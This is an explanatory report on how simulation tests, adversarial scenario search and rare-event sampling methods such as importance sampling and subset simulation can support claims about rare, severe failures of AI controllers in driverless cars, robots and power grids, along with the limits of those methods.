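# Simulation tests as evidence about rare, severe failures of AI controllers

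## What a claim about rare failures says, and why simulators are used to support it

An AI controller is a system, wholly or partly learned from data, that decides the physical actions of a vehicle, a robot or a power grid. One example is the software that drives a driverless taxi. Most of a controller's failures, such as a jerky stop or a wrong lane, are small and happen often enough for developers to notice and fix them. A few are severe enough to kill someone or black out a region, but so rare that ordinary testing almost never reveals them. The tail risk is the probability and severity of these rare failures taken together. Developers want to know the tail risk before they put a controller into service, so they run the controller in a simulator, a program that imitates the machine and its surroundings.

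Two further terms specify what a measured risk refers to. Exposure is how often a given situation occurs in real operation, per mile, hour or task. The operational design domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer intends the system. For driverless vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes restrictions on geography and time of day in this domain, along with the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A taxi that is not allowed to drive in snow has no exposure to snow, so its safety record provides no evidence about how safely it would drive in those conditions.

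| Term | Driving | Robotics | Grid control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI controller | Software that steers and brakes a driverless taxi | Learned software that moves a warehouse arm | Learned software that sets the output of grid batteries |
| Tail risk | Chance per mile of killing a pedestrian | Chance per hour of crushing a worker's hand | Chance per year of a regional blackout, and its size |
| Exposure | Left turns across oncoming traffic per 1,000 miles | Times per shift that a person reaches into the arm's workspace | Sudden losses of a large generator per year |
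| Operational design domain | Mapped city streets up to 45 mph, no snow | One work cell, parts under 5 kg | One regional network, within a stated range of demand |

### The parts of a claim

Companies often publish statements less precise than a failure rate. When Waymo (2026) announced its Waymo World Model, it described its software "navigating billions of miles in virtual worlds". According to Compton (2026), Tesla's head of AI told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Neither statement is a claim about tail risk, which would need an event, a unit of exposure, a rate, a confidence level and a software version.

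The slogan "safe in a billion simulated miles" is too vague to check. "Safe" could mean no deaths, no injuries or no contact with anything, and these differ in frequency by a factor of a hundred or more. "Miles" could mean empty motorway or school streets at three in the afternoon. The slogan gives no rate or confidence level, and the billion miles may be spread across forty successive versions of the software, most of them retired. A complete version might be "Release 8.2, driving without a human in Phoenix on streets up to 45 mph, over the mix of routes, hours and weather that the fleet serves, causes fewer than 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence." A reader can check this claim, or at least say what would count against it. It also makes clear that the evidence requires an inference from simulated miles to real miles in Phoenix.

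The unit of exposure can be ambiguous even for real driving. In December 2026 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous miles", but Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total mixed supervised and unsupervised operation. A supervisor who takes the wheel in time prevents a crash that would otherwise have been counted, so supervised and unsupervised miles cannot be added together without a correction.

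### Why real operation is slow evidence

Suppose a controller has the same small probability p of failing in each trial, where a trial might be one mile, and suppose that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

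(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons reporting complication rates of zero use it for series of more than 30 patients.

The bound means that a controller with a failure rate above 3/n would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate is probably near 3/n, or that the rate has a 95% probability of being below that value.

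Applied to Tesla's 380,000 miles, the rule gives an upper bound of about 790 "notable incidents" per 100 million miles. American drivers had about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. If "notable" meant a crash that someone would report, 380,000 miles would be too few to tell whether the controller crashes four times as often as people do or hardly ever crashes.

Claims about deaths require far more driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, starts from the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.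 The same calculation gives only 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, which is why early road testing could provide evidence about minor collisions but not about deaths.

This case requires the fewest miles because it assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20% at the same confidence, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, because precision depends almost entirely on the number of deaths observed. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving it, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years.

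Fleets have grown since then, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) shows that at least one company can accumulate mileage of this order. But a fleet collects these miles after release, when the public is exposed to whatever risk the cars pose, and the software changes over the years it takes to collect them.

A software change may restart the count of miles, because the rule of three assumes one fixed p and each new release has its own. If a developer ships a release every 10 million miles and credits each with only its own driving, a death-free record bounds the rate at 30 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 28 times the human figure. The developer can argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small change, and sometimes this is clearly true. It is harder to argue for a learned component, because retraining it to fix one behaviour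 can unintentionally change others, and the old mileage cannot show whether it has. The European Commission rules tie an approval to an identification number for the relevant software, which at least makes it possible to trace which software was approved.

Kalra and Paddock listed simulation among the methods that could supplement road testing. Simulation hurts nobody, runs on thousands of computers at once, and lets a developer put a new release through every old test overnight. However, Liu and Feng (2022) point out in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that when an event is rare, almost all the data contain next to no information about it, so the amount needed grows steeply as the event gets rarer. They see the same difficulty in medical robots and aerospace systems. A simulator that reproduced traffic exactly as it occurs would still need 275 million death-free simulated miles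 to reach the same bound. Developers therefore often use importance sampling, which simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and then weights the results to estimate the true rate.

### What goes into a simulator

A driving simulator has to model the scene (roads, buildings, light and weather), the other actors moving through it, the signals the vehicle's sensors would return, the physics of tyres and brakes, and the delays between sensing, computing and acting. For a robot arm, contact and friction are the hard physics to simulate. A power grid simulator has to model the electrical behaviour of generators and lines, how consumers use electricity, and the fractions of a second that protective switches take to open. Testers give the simulator scenarios, which describe a situation and how it unfolds, including the place, the conditions and the behaviour of others.

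Simulators leave out parts of the real system, and a mileage total does not show which. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (Fadaie, 2019) credited Waymo with 5 billion simulated miles in a simulator that did not cover perception, so no crash in those miles could have come from a camera missing a pedestrian. A world model is a learned model that generates what a controller would sense after each action. Waymo's, the Waymo World Model, generates camera images and lidar (laser distance measurements), so its simulated miles in 2026 can test perception, which the miles counted in 2019 did not.

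The cheapest kind of test replays a recording. The controller receives the camera images from a real drive, and testers look at what it would have done. But if it brakes a second earlier than the recorded car did, the images still show the view from the recorded car's position, and the cyclist behind still reacts to the recorded car. In closed-loop simulation, the controller's actions change what it senses next, so an early mistake can grow into a crash or the controller can recover from it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes closed-loop simulation as essential for both training and testing. Counterfactual simulation, which estimates what would have happened in a real event if something had been different, such as the driver, also depends on it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey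 of 235 studies, cites work in which tests on fixed inputs and tests with feedback identified different inputs as causing failures.

Testers can also put real parts into the loop:

- In software-in-the-loop testing the controller's actual code runs on ordinary computers against a simulated world.
- Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds the physical computer or another component that will go into the product, which brings in real processing delays. Grid engineers do the same when they wire a real protective relay to a simulated network.
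- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing a real car moves on a track or a test bed while some or all of the traffic it senses is virtual.

Labels such as "hardware-in-the-loop" are imprecise, and two tests with the same label may share very little. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore prefer to ask separately whether the scenario, the actors, the perception, the localization (the car's estimate of its own position), the actuation and the control computer are real or simulated.

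### Four uses of a simulation result

How good a simulator has to be depends on what someone does with the result.

Finding failures is the least demanding use of a simulator. Many engineers use adversarial search, which automatically looks for situations in which the controller goes wrong. Waymo's World Model can simulate a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. A crash in such a simulation is useful if it reveals a real defect, even though nobody knows how often cars encounter elephants.

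Comparing versions requires somewhat more of the simulator. If release 9 crashes in 40 simulated scenarios and release 8 crashed in 60, the improvement may be real even if the simulator is crude, because many of its errors affect both releases alike and largely cancel out. They stop cancelling out when the new release depends on something the simulator gets wrong, such as reflections from a wet road.

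A pass/fail decision depends on a threshold, often on a simulation benchmark, which is a fixed set of simulated tests with a scoring rule. If a score is near the threshold, an error in it can change the outcome. For approval tests, the 2022 European regulation accepts simulation only alongside track and road driving. It also requires a credibility assessment, a documented judgement that the simulator is accurate enough for its stated use.

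A claim about rare, severe failures needs an estimate of their real-world rate, which is the most demanding use of a simulator. The simulator has to produce the right outcomes. It also has to produce situations in their real-world proportions, or its users have to know those proportions well enough to correct the results. Users cannot turn a count of simulated crashes into a rate unless they know how many hours or miles of operation it represents.

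### Three ways for the estimate to be wrong

The rule of three measures the error that comes from having too few simulation runs. More runs shrink this error, and a confidence interval measures only what remains of it.

Running more simulations doesn't correct a wrong model, because every run repeats the same mistakes. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulator and what happens in the corresponding real situation, and it can mislead in either direction. If simulated brakes grip better than real ones, a controller may pass in simulation and fail in reality, which is false confidence. If a poorly drawn pedestrian confuses a camera system that handles real people well, the controller fails in simulation and passes in reality, which is a false alarm. False confidence is more dangerous because the defect reaches the road, while a false alarm mostly wastes engineers'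 time.

Missed failures and false ones can also cancel out in the total. A simulator that misses ten real failures and produces ten that wouldn't happen in reality will still give the correct failure rate. Matching totals are therefore weak evidence that a simulator is accurate. For stronger evidence, testers run paired tests, in which the same controller goes through matching situations in simulation and in the physical world. The driverless-vehicle company Waabi reports a 99.7% "realism score" from its own paired method, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). That is close agreement overall, but how much it shows about rare, severe failures depends on what happens in the other 0.3% and whether the paired situations included any dangerous ones.

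The error from omitted situations is the hardest to estimate, because those situations appear in neither the runs nor the paired tests. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, made this his main objection to an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. In an interview published as *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), he asked for the weather, road and vehicle conditions behind the number and for a link between simulated and real miles. He also asked for a coverage criterion, a way to show that the tests include every kind of dangerous situation. Conventional software engineering has such criteria, but he thinks nobody has built one for driverless cars.

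Arithmetic supports the worry behind that standard, though the standard itself may be too strict, since human drivers get their licences without meeting it. Suppose that one kind of roadworks, missing from the simulator, leads a controller to kill someone once per 100 million real miles. A billion simulated miles without a death would put the upper bound at 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the true rate, and ten billion would put it at 0.03.

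## Searching a simulator for failures

Testers build difficult situations instead of waiting for ordinary simulated traffic to produce rare dangers, and look for the situations that the controller handles badly. They find defects that years of ordinary driving might miss, but they do not learn how often those defects would cause harm on the road.

### Where the scenarios come from

*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of detail in scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a car driving fast on a straight road. A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a speed between 10 and 20 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes every value, and the simulator runs scenarios of this kind.

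Many scenarios are still written by hand, so they cover only situations their designers thought of. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) designed 17 new classes of scenario for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, including wild animals crossing the street and a wall across the road printed with a picture of a road.

Crash records contain situations that designers might not think of. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) started from 143 Chinese crashes between passenger cars and concentrated on rear-end collisions. Zhou described these with four parameters (the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and how hard the front car brakes) and divided each parameter's range into small steps, which gave 60,480 concrete scenarios. However, Zhou set all of them on a straight, dry road in clear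 daylight, because those conditions were the most common in the records. The tests therefore include no four-way intersections, where about a quarter of the 143 crashes happened, and no night driving, which accounted for 28%. Records of human crashes also lack mistakes that only a machine would make.

Engineers can rebuild a scene from a fleet's sensor logs and change it. Waymo reports that such reconstructions break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because no camera recorded the view from there. Waymo's world model, built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model Genie 3, generates the missing views. Engineers can control a simulation with driving inputs, the layout of the road and its users, or written instructions. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

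Genie 3 was trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can generate events that Waymo's fleet has never encountered. The results are hard to check because, if no Waymo car has recorded an elephant, for example, engineers have no real lidar data to compare with the generated one. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

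Testers can also write scenarios as code. Scenic, a programming language made for this purpose, lets them give each value a range or a probability distribution and then sample concrete scenarios. Language models can now do some of the writing. In *PCASim* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues use one to translate a user's plain description into a scenario language, and another program converts the result into simulator code.

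### A pedestrian with three parameters

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The simulated car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses at 1 metre per second, hesitates partway and then continues. Three numbers define each test:

- how long after the car sets off the pedestrian starts to walk (7 to 15 seconds)
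- how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating (4 to 7 metres)
- how long the hesitation lasts (1 to 3 seconds)

The safety rule was that the centre of the car must stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian at every moment. The score for a run is the closest distance minus 2.5 metres, so a negative score means that the car broke the rule. Of 1,294 runs with values drawn evenly from the three ranges, 2% broke it. Four of the cases show how the score behaves:

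| Start delay (s) | Walk (m) | Hesitation (s) | Closest distance (m) | Score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.53 | 4.24 | 2.93 | 1.91 | −0.59 |
| 10.54 | 4.50 | 2.67 | 2.23 | −0.27 |
| 9.97 | 4.92 | 1.03 | 5.85 | +3.35 |
| 7.64 | 6.88 | 2.85 | 5.45 | +2.95 |

In the third row, the pedestrian starts about half a second earlier than in the second, walks 40 centimetres further and hesitates for 1.6 seconds less. The closest distance more than doubles. A tester who tried a few values by hand could easily have missed the dangerous combinations.

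Fremont and colleagues drew their values at random. An adversarial search uses each result to choose the next test:

1. The tester chooses the parameters, their ranges and a safety rule.
2. The simulator runs the controller through one concrete scenario.
3. A program scores how close the controller came to breaking the rule.
4. An algorithm uses the scores so far to pick new values, and the process returns to step 2 until the time or the budget runs out.

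A bare pass or fail would give the algorithm little information for choosing the next test. With a distance, it can rank a pass at 3 metres as more promising than a pass at 14 metres, and try similar values next. But a score can mislead. Apollo's simulated car extends 2.1 metres from its centre to the front bumper and only 0.95 metres to the side. A distance of 2.3 metres from the car's centre is therefore almost a collision if the pedestrian is in front of the car, but leaves more than a metre of clearance if the pedestrian is beside it.

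The 2% depends on ranges that the experimenters chose, so it is not a failure rate for real pedestrians. If they had allowed start delays of up to 23 seconds, and the car had handled all the later pedestrians safely, the share would have fallen to 1% with the same software defect. To turn the share into a rate, they would need to know how often cars meet each combination of timings in real traffic.

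### How the algorithm picks the next run

Falsification means searching for a counterexample to a precisely stated rule. Early tools, from around 2010, required engineers to write the rules and parameters by hand. Many later searches used evolutionary algorithms, which keep the scenarios with the worst scores, combine their values and make small random changes.

Bayesian optimisation suits simulators in which each run takes a lot of computation. After a few initial runs, a statistical model predicts the score of every untested scenario and the uncertainty of each prediction. A selection rule then picks the next scenario to run, balancing scenarios that look dangerous against those whose predictions are uncertain. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, tested the method on a motion planner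 for a two-lane highway. They first ran a full grid of 1,331 combinations of the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. The 108 failures formed two clusters. In one the car left the road, and in the other the planner's solver could not find any path from the starting conditions.

The Bayesian search usually found its first example of each cluster in fewer than 100 runs. But when it used a greedy rule that favoured scenarios close to known bad ones, and sideways movement was the score, 5 of 10 repeats missed one of the clusters within the limit of 150 runs. A more balanced rule found both. The search also stopped once it had found both clusters. A real tester wouldn't have this help, since the researchers knew that there were two only because they had already run the whole grid.

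Awasthi and colleagues then added wind, road friction and the car's position in its lane, which gave a new grid of 19,800 combinations. The same planner failed in 35% of them, compared with 8% of the earlier grid, which did not include gales or icy roads.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to a failure. Engineers first applied it to a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as:

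maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here s₀ to sₜ are the successive states of the simulation, a₀ to aₜ are the disturbances the search introduces, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. P is the probability of the whole path.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. At each step the search set the pedestrians' acceleration and the amount of error added to the car's sensor readings. Each choice carried a penalty of log(1 + M), where M measures how far the choice departed from the behaviour predicted by an assumed pedestrian model. A run without a collision received a further penalty of 10,000, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end. The total penalty was therefore lowest for a collision that needed as little unusual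 behaviour as possible.

The search found collisions in all three set-ups. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian in two of them, including one where the pedestrian turned towards the car. In the third they blamed the car, because its software ignored people until they had stepped into the road. They had deliberately used a simple driving model they knew was unsafe, but the result still suggested a specific repair, which was to have the car watch for people beyond the kerb.

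Other researchers train the road users. In PCASim, an adversarial vehicle learns by trial and error to drive aggressively around the controller. The researchers then freeze its behaviour and train the controller to avoid it. They add the encounters that the controller survives to the scenario library, so every encounter added this way can at least be survived.

You can't tell from a poor score what went wrong. Two controllers that crash can get the same score even if the first detected another vehicle late and the second kept changing its steering. In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore analyse the controller before they generate new tests. Their system records which parts of the image influenced each decision, how uncertain the controller was and how abruptly its commands changed. An AI model that reads images and text diagnoses the failure, a language model designs new scenarios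 to provoke the same weakness, and the controller trains on them.

Do and colleagues tried this on four controllers in five kinds of dangerous scene, including sudden braking and wrong-way drivers. Retraining raised the controllers' average success rates from 22–37% to 86–93%, compared with 58–70% after retraining with the better of two rival methods. The test scenes came from a pool that SPHINX and its rivals had generated, so each controller faced the kinds of scene it had trained on. The gains are good evidence that developers can use search to repair a controller's known weaknesses in simulation, but much weaker evidence about weaknesses that none of the methods searched for.

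### What a found failure shows

A failure shows a weakness in the simulated system, and a careful experiment can identify the cause. Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar CARLA scenario and the other an altered version of it. Seven learned controllers had success rates that were on average 22.8% lower on the altered routes. One of them, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact positions of surrounding objects from the simulator, yet its success rate still fell from 85% to 58%. When the altered scenario was a wall with a road printed on it, the four strongest controllers, including one with lidar, fell from near-perfect scores to zero. A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95% of the altered routes, so the tests were not impossible.

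Gerstenecker and colleagues do not argue that these results transfer directly to real roads. The benchmark also does not measure how often cars encounter each situation. Blocked roads are common, but most cars will never encounter a wall painted to look like a road.

The simulator itself can cause a failure. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran lane-keeping systems in three simulators. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. When they searched with a single simulator, an average of 47% of the failures also occurred in the others. Searching with two simulators at once raised this to 70%. Comparing simulators helps filter out failures caused by the simulator, but it isn't conclusive. All three may share the same error, and a failure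 that appears in only one may be real if the others leave out the physics that causes it.

Some tests are impossible to pass. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) argues that most methods for generating critical tests ignore what the vehicle can physically do. A tester can easily make another car cut in too late for braking to help, and then reject the controller for a crash it did not cause. In the motion-planner study, the simulated car never moved in the cases where the solver failed, so those cases show the planner's limits but not what would have happened on the road.

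### When a search finds nothing

A search may find no failures because of the simulator's limits rather than the controller's safety. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compares searches for dangerous cut-ins, in which a slower vehicle moves into the car's lane, in two simulators. The simple one gave the controller the exact position of everything and used simplified vehicle physics, while the detailed one simulated lidar and fuller physics. In two and a half hours, a search in the simple simulator ran about 612 tests and found no failures that the detailed one confirmed. In the same time, a search in the detailed simulator ran 320 tests and found about 129 failures.

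The rule of three does not apply here, because an adversarial search chooses each trial based on the earlier ones. If it did apply, no failures in 612 trials would give an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate. The 40% failure share in the detailed simulator isn't an estimate of the failure rate either, because the search was steering towards failures.

The same experiments show why overall agreement between simulators is a poor guide to rare failures. Across 592 scenarios, the two kinds of simulator produced the same pass-or-fail result 78.5% of the time for one driving system and 62.3% for another. Most of these matching results were passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of the scenarios.

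A controller that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one. Li and colleagues checked eight open autopilots and found that most were inconsistent in this way, so testers cannot assume that passing a hard test covers the easier cases they did not run. A search is also limited to the scenarios that its parameters can describe. The Apollo test cannot produce a pedestrian who turns round and walks back, because none of its three parameters describes that movement.

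### Making the failures plausible and likely

Defenders of adversarial search reply that testers can rule out absurd scenarios and rank the rest by likelihood. This answers part of the objection. Fail2Drive checks that a driver can solve its scenarios, and SPHINX rejects scenarios that are physically impossible or in which other traffic breaks the rules of the road. Such filters reduce the number of failures that engineers waste time on.

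Filters that are too strict, however, remove real dangers, because people do run red lights and drive the wrong way. SPHINX's test scenes include a wrong-way driver, which is hard to reconcile with its rule about other traffic. Koren and colleagues suggested counting only collisions for which the car is responsible. That would help engineers decide what to repair, but Zhong and colleagues argue that a car should also avoid crashes that others cause when it can. They are surely right when the goal is to estimate tail risk, because the passengers are hurt regardless of who is to blame.

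A ranking of failures by likelihood is only as good as its model of how people behave. In the crosswalk study, the model assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average, with random variations whose size the researchers chose. The model would rate a child running after a ball as extremely unlikely, however often that happens on a street beside a school.

Even with a perfect model, the most likely path to a failure does not give the probability of failure. Suppose that one defect causes a crash along a single path with a probability of 1 in 10 million, and another causes crashes along a thousand separate paths, each with a probability of 1 in a billion. Adaptive stress testing would rank the first defect higher, although the second causes ten times as many crashes. To estimate the failure rate, testers have to add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure, including those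 the search never visited.

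## Estimating failure rates inside a simulator

To estimate a failure rate, testers have to know how probable each situation is as well as which situations end in failure. Let X stand for everything that varies by chance from one simulated run to the next, such as the behaviour of other drivers, the strength of the wind or the load on a power grid. Let P₀ be the distribution that the testers assume for X. They want to estimate

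p = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ)

where f(X) scores how safely the controller got through the run, and any score of γ or below counts as a failure. The 2% of runs in which Apollo came too close to the pedestrian was an estimate of this kind, with three evenly spread ranges as its P₀.

### Where the assumed distribution comes from

Some researchers learn P₀ from recordings. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate drivers filmed on Interstate 80 in California, but chose the distributions of the cars' starting positions and speeds themselves.

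Other researchers specify P₀ themselves. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial driverless truck. In their simulation, a car cuts in and the truck misjudges the car's position by a random error. The lengthwise error has a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance. Instead of measuring a real sensor, they assumed the worst error distribution that a specification would allow, so a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. This argument is reasonable for the size of the errors but weaker for their timing, because the model's errors are independent from one moment to the next. A real sensor that misplaces a car may keep misplacing it for a second or more, which is extremely improbable in the model.

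Even a learned distribution is based on little data in its tails. At the American crash rate, a million miles of recordings would contain about two crashes. Data are also scarce in the tails of a single quantity's distribution. The largest of 10,000 measurements from a normal distribution will usually lie about 4 standard deviations from the mean. If the controller fails only beyond 5 standard deviations, its estimated failure rate depends on the shape of the curve the researchers chose to fit.

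Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, try to use crash statistics to correct the tails. Each of their simulated drivers has a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a time. They adjust the rates of such errors and rerun the simulation until the mix of crash types resembles the real one. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), reports 2.93 crashes between human drivers per million simulated miles, compared with 3.00 on Michigan's roads. The match is reassuring, but weaker evidence than a successful prediction because they tuned the simulation to crash data. It also does not show how people would behave around a driverless car. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026)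 uses crash records more directly, retrieving real crashes that fit the current scene to guide the simulated traffic.

### Importance sampling: 570 runs instead of 350 million

Suppose a single disturbance, such as a gust of wind, follows a standard normal distribution, and the controller fails whenever the disturbance exceeds 5. The failure probability p is then about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. With N plain runs, the relative standard error (the typical error as a share of p) is about 1/√(Np). Reducing it to 10% takes 100/p runs, or about 350 million, of which only about 100 will fail.

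Importance sampling draws the disturbances from a different distribution, q, under which failures are common. Here q can be a normal distribution centred on 5, so that half the runs fail. Each failure then counts as a small fraction of a failure, to compensate for how much more often q produces it:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) · 1[run i fails], with w(x) = p₀(x)/q(x)

The bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and p₀ is the density of the original distribution. In this example, the weight is w(x) = e^(12.5 − 5x).

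| Disturbance drawn | Does the controller fail? | Amount added to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | No | 0 |
| 5.1 | Yes | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5.5 | Yes | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6.0 | Yes | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 7.0 | Yes | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A disturbance of 7 adds almost nothing to the estimate because the sampler produces it about 6 billion times more often than the original distribution does. The average squared contribution of a run is e²⁵ × P(Z > 10) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹³, or about 6.7 times p², where Z is a standard normal variable. Subtracting 1 from 6.7 gives a relative variance of 5.7 per run, and dividing that by 0.1² gives about 570 runs for the same 10% error.

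### Failures that the sampler misses

Now suppose the controller also fails when the disturbance falls below −5, because a gust from the other side exposes a different defect. The true failure rate doubles to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, but the sampler centred on 5 produces a value below −5 only about once in 10²³ runs. After 570 runs the tester will still get an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with an apparent error of 10%, and no sign in the results that half the failures are missing. If the second kind of failure began at −4, the estimate would be more than 100 times too low.

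This estimate is still statistically unbiased. Unbiasedness only requires q to give some probability to every situation in which the controller can fail, and a normal distribution gives some probability to every value. Over enough repetitions, an occasional run below −5, with a weight of more than 10¹⁶, would make up the missing half. But the tester would need about 10²⁵ runs to reach a true error of 10%, far more than plain sampling requires.

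In the lecture *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. In the original example, halving the sampler's standard deviation gives infinite variance. The draws then cluster around 5, which looks efficient, but the weights grow without limit as the disturbances get larger.

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed taking some of the draws from the original distribution as a safeguard. If a tenth of them come from there, no weight can exceed 10. This limits how much one run can distort the estimate, but it does little to help find the failures below −5. Of 570 runs, 57 would come from the original distribution, and the chance that any of them falls below −5 is about 1 in 60,000. A sampler with one peak at 5 and another at −5 would give the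 right answer in 570 runs, but the tester would have to know about both regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of several distributions as the runs come in, and accurately estimates probabilities down to 10⁻⁵ in numerical examples.

The truck study shows how much the choice of sampler can matter. Warner and colleagues got no collisions from 2,000 plain runs. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 95% of 300 runs, but it tended to converge on a single pattern of sensor errors. Another method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far, caused collisions in only 3% of 300 runs. These collisions were more varied and much more probable under the assumed distribution, so they contribute more to the failure rate. Warner and colleagues did not estimate that rate.

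### The curse of rarity

A real scenario contains hundreds of random quantities, and the weight of a run is the product of one ratio for each quantity that the sampler changes. If a sampler shifts each of d independent standard normal disturbances by half a standard deviation, the average squared weight is e^(d/4), which is about 1.3 for one disturbance, 12 for ten and 70 billion for a hundred. With a hundred disturbances, a few runs can account for most of the estimate.

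Liu and Feng distinguish their "curse of rarity", the scarcity of data about rare events, from the better-known curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the data needed as the number of variables rises. They argue that driving has both problems, and that each hinders the remedy for the other. Importance sampling can deal with rare events, but it can break down when there are many variables. Deep learning handles many variables but needs plenty of informative examples, which are scarce when the events are rare.

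### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. If F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly dangerous sets of situations, each containing the next and the last being failure itself, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₙ | Fₙ₋₁)

Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, describes the usual procedure:

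1. Run a batch of situations from the assumed distribution and rank them by how close they came to failure.
2. Keep the most dangerous tenth. The score of the mildest situation kept becomes the new threshold.
3. Make random changes to the situations kept. Accept them at a rate that respects the assumed distribution, and only if the result stays beyond the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a large share of the batch fails, then multiply the shares together.

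In the wind example, the thresholds would be about 1.3, 2.3, 3.1, 3.7, 4.3 and 4.8. About 29% of the disturbances beyond the last threshold exceed 5, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.29, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Reducing the error to 10% would take at least 36,000 runs, and more in practice because the altered situations resemble one another. This is many more than 570, but the tester does not need to know in advance where the failures are.

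The tester needs a score that rises as the system approaches any failure. If the score is the signed disturbance, the first step discards every gust from the left, including those below −5 that cause failures. If the score is the size of the gust, regardless of direction, the procedure can find failures from gusts on either side. A similar problem arises if the score for a driving controller measures how hard the car brakes. If the controller never detects a pedestrian, the car does not brake, so the score does not rise before the failure.

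Åsljung compared several scores on an adaptive cruise control in simulated cut-ins. All gave estimates fairly close to the true simulated rate, and scores based on the point where a crash becomes unavoidable did slightly better. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods, practitioners reported that they already use similar techniques but named the large number of variables as a key limitation.

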